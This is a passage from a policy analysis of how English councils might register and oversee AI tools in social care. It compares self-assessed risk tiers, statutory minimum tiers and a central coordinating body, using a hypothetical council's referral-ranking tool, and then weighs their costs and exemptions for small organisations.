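The lower tier would also hide the problem with relatives' referrals, because Westmere would no longer have to test by group and a random sample of 300 referrals would include only about three urgent ones from relatives.

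Westmere might also leave a system out of its register. Warwick Law in the Community's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Local Authority 'Front Door' Triage Services* (2025) asked 14 councils in the West Midlands about AI in the services that handle residents' first contact. Telford and Wrekin said it had a virtual assistant but that this was not AI, while Stoke-on-Trent mentioned an automated phone system more than 17 years old. Three councils had not given a substantive answer by the time the brief was written. A duty to register "AI" would need a definition based on what the software does.

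### If the law sets minimum tiers

Under the next design, Parliament would set a minimum tier for each type of use. Systems that only give information would start in the low tier, those that write in someone's care record in the medium tier, and those that affect who gets care or how soon in the high tier. Any low or medium system that affected more than 50,000 people a year would move up one tier. As in Canada, each tier would have binding safeguards, but a council couldn't lower its system's tier by giving better answers to a questionnaire.

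This would require a new law. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the health department in November, is non-statutory guidance for England.

Westmere's ranking tool would now have to go in the high tier, so the council would test it separately for each group and find the problem with relatives' referrals. A fixed tier also avoids arguments, because the safeguards apply without anyone having to agree on the chance of a death.

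The register would be less effective at catching gradual changes. If Supplier B updated the note-writing tool to suggest how urgent each person's needs are, the tool would influence who gets care first, but its entry would still describe it as transcription. This worry is realistic because people told Lacey that some tools may be moving from recording speech to interpreting it, and that AI summaries can shape a professional's judgement even when the professional is formally responsible. The trigger in Westmere's entry would help only if someone noticed the new feature.

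A council could also get around the 50,000-person threshold by replacing one chatbot for 60,000 residents with two for 30,000 each. Both would fall in the low tier. The law could prevent this by counting together everyone who uses the same model at the same council.

Fixed tiers will sometimes be too strict. A tool that ranks 40 referrals a year would need the same safeguards as one that ranks 6,000. That is defensible, because a missed case is just as bad for the person concerned, but the cost per referral would be much higher.

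### If a central body combines the entries

The last design adds a central body that collects every council's register and requires joint exercises. It would see that Westmere's chatbot and note-writing tool both depend on model P, and that the tools of dozens of other councils might too. System C's *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount*, a supplier's own account, describes one documentation tool in 15 councils. If Rickman's results for Gemma held for a model in current use, the central body could check the registers to find which councils to warn.

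It could also find group errors sooner. Ten councils like Westmere with the same ranking tool would together have about 150 urgent referrals from relatives each quarter, enough to reveal the problem within that time. The central body could find some missing entries by comparing the registers with suppliers' customer lists.

The closest existing thing is the quarterly sessions run by the Social Care Institute for Excellence with funding from the health department. The first, in August 2026, attracted 54 people, and the organisers pass on emerging problems to the department. Lacey reports that participants found the existing ways of sharing problems inconsistent. The sessions should help, but his published report names no councils or products, so Westmere couldn't use it to check its own software.

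Joint exercises would test what happens when many councils lose the same model on the same day. Westmere writes up about 12 assessments per working day. If the tool saves Westmere as much time as it saved Swindon, losing it would add 2.5 hours to each assessment, or about 30 hours a day, which is the work of four full-time staff. Westmere couldn't borrow staff from neighbouring councils that had lost the same model, and it might already have cut its own posts.

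Eichler (2026) reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that the council is consulting on cutting the equivalent of 22 full-time jobs while an AI tool takes over administrative work. The deputy leader described AI as a way to transform services, not to remove staff, but the union Unison argued that the jobs were critical to keeping people safe. An exercise could show whether the remaining staff could cope without the software.

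| Error | Westmere scores itself | Minimum tiers | Central body as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured the error rate | Often catches it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| The tier is too low | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| A system is missing from the register | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| The tool often fails one small group | Rarely | Usually | Usually, and sooner |
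| An update gives the tool a new role | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Many councils share a faulty model | No | No | Usually |
| Staff can't cope without the tool | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
| Staff and the tool make the same mistake | No | No | Rarely |

The risk in the last row is the hardest to fix. A ranking tool learns what "urgent" means from past decisions. If staff have underrated self-neglect for years, the tool will too, and every test against those decisions will make it look accurate. Essex County Council told its committee that the model performed broadly as well as people, which is reassuring only if people's decisions were right. Its staff also noticed that some people whose cases the model had misjudged were later referred again. Westmere could build on this by phoning a random sample of people a month after it closed their referrals.

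### Planning for a risk and creating one

The comparison with emergency planning is weakest on incentives. Responders mostly plan for emergencies they don't cause. Rating a flood too low saves them some planning but doesn't make the flood any less likely. Westmere creates the risk by switching on the ranking tool, and a low score lets it keep more of the savings. Letting deployers score their own risks is therefore less safe than letting responders do so.

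Councils can be under considerable financial pressure. Eichler puts Worcestershire's budget gap for next year at £98 million. People told Lacey that the need to save money might lead councils to introduce AI before they had properly considered the legal and ethical problems. Once a council has budgeted for the expected savings, it may find the tool very hard to switch off.

Deployers can also avoid a risk altogether by not using the system, whereas the forum behind a Community Risk Register can't prevent a storm. An AI register should therefore cover whether to use the system at all, which requires comparing it with the alternative. Westmere's tool misses 12% of urgent cases, but if tired staff with a long backlog miss 15%, refusing to use it could do more harm. Each entry should include the error rate and the waiting time without AI, which the council would have to measure before it started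 using the tool.

A deployer's job is easier than a forum's in one respect, because it can count its mistakes. Westmere handles 24 referrals a day, whereas a forum may never see the catastrophic flood it is planning for. Westmere therefore has much less excuse for relying on a vague label such as "moderate".

### What would it cost?

Published estimates give only a rough idea of the cost. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That looks low for Westmere's ranking tool. If staff spent ten minutes reading each referral, they would need 1,000 hours a year, although they would do most of that work even without AI.

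The register itself would take less staff time. On rough assumptions, Westmere would need 300 hours a year, or eight weeks of one person's time: 150 hours to check 300 notes against recordings, 25 to check 300 chatbot answers, 75 for two half-day exercises with ten staff, and 50 to write and update the entries. At Swindon's rate, the note-writing tool alone would save 7,500 hours. Even if it saved a quarter of that, the register would use about 16% of the time saved.

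A qualified person may be harder to find than the staff hours. Warwick Law in the Community cites a government review that found only 2% of council staff are digital professionals, the lowest share in the public sector.

The case for an exemption is much stronger for small organisations, because some of the work doesn't shrink with the number of people they serve. A charity that wrote up 100 assessments a year would save about 250 hours at Swindon's rate. Checking those 100 notes against recordings would take 50 hours, and the charity would still have to write an entry and train someone to keep it up to date. A council with 3,000 assessments can spread the writing and training over 30 times as many.

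But a complete exemption would hide which small organisations share a supplier. A better compromise would be to let them adopt a standard entry that the supplier writes and the central body checks, as long as they name the system and its model, state how many people it affects and report serious errors. That might take a few hours a year. High-tier uses should have no exemption, because overlooking someone in urgent need is just as dangerous when the organisation is small.

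Some small organisations would then have to give up a useful tool, and their clients might wait longer for care. Staff might also keep using AI without telling anyone, which some people who spoke to Lacey warned could happen if employers ban it. Shared testing would make these outcomes less likely, because a charity that can't afford its own tests could rely on results from similar organisations. It would only have to check that its staff and clients were not very different from theirs.
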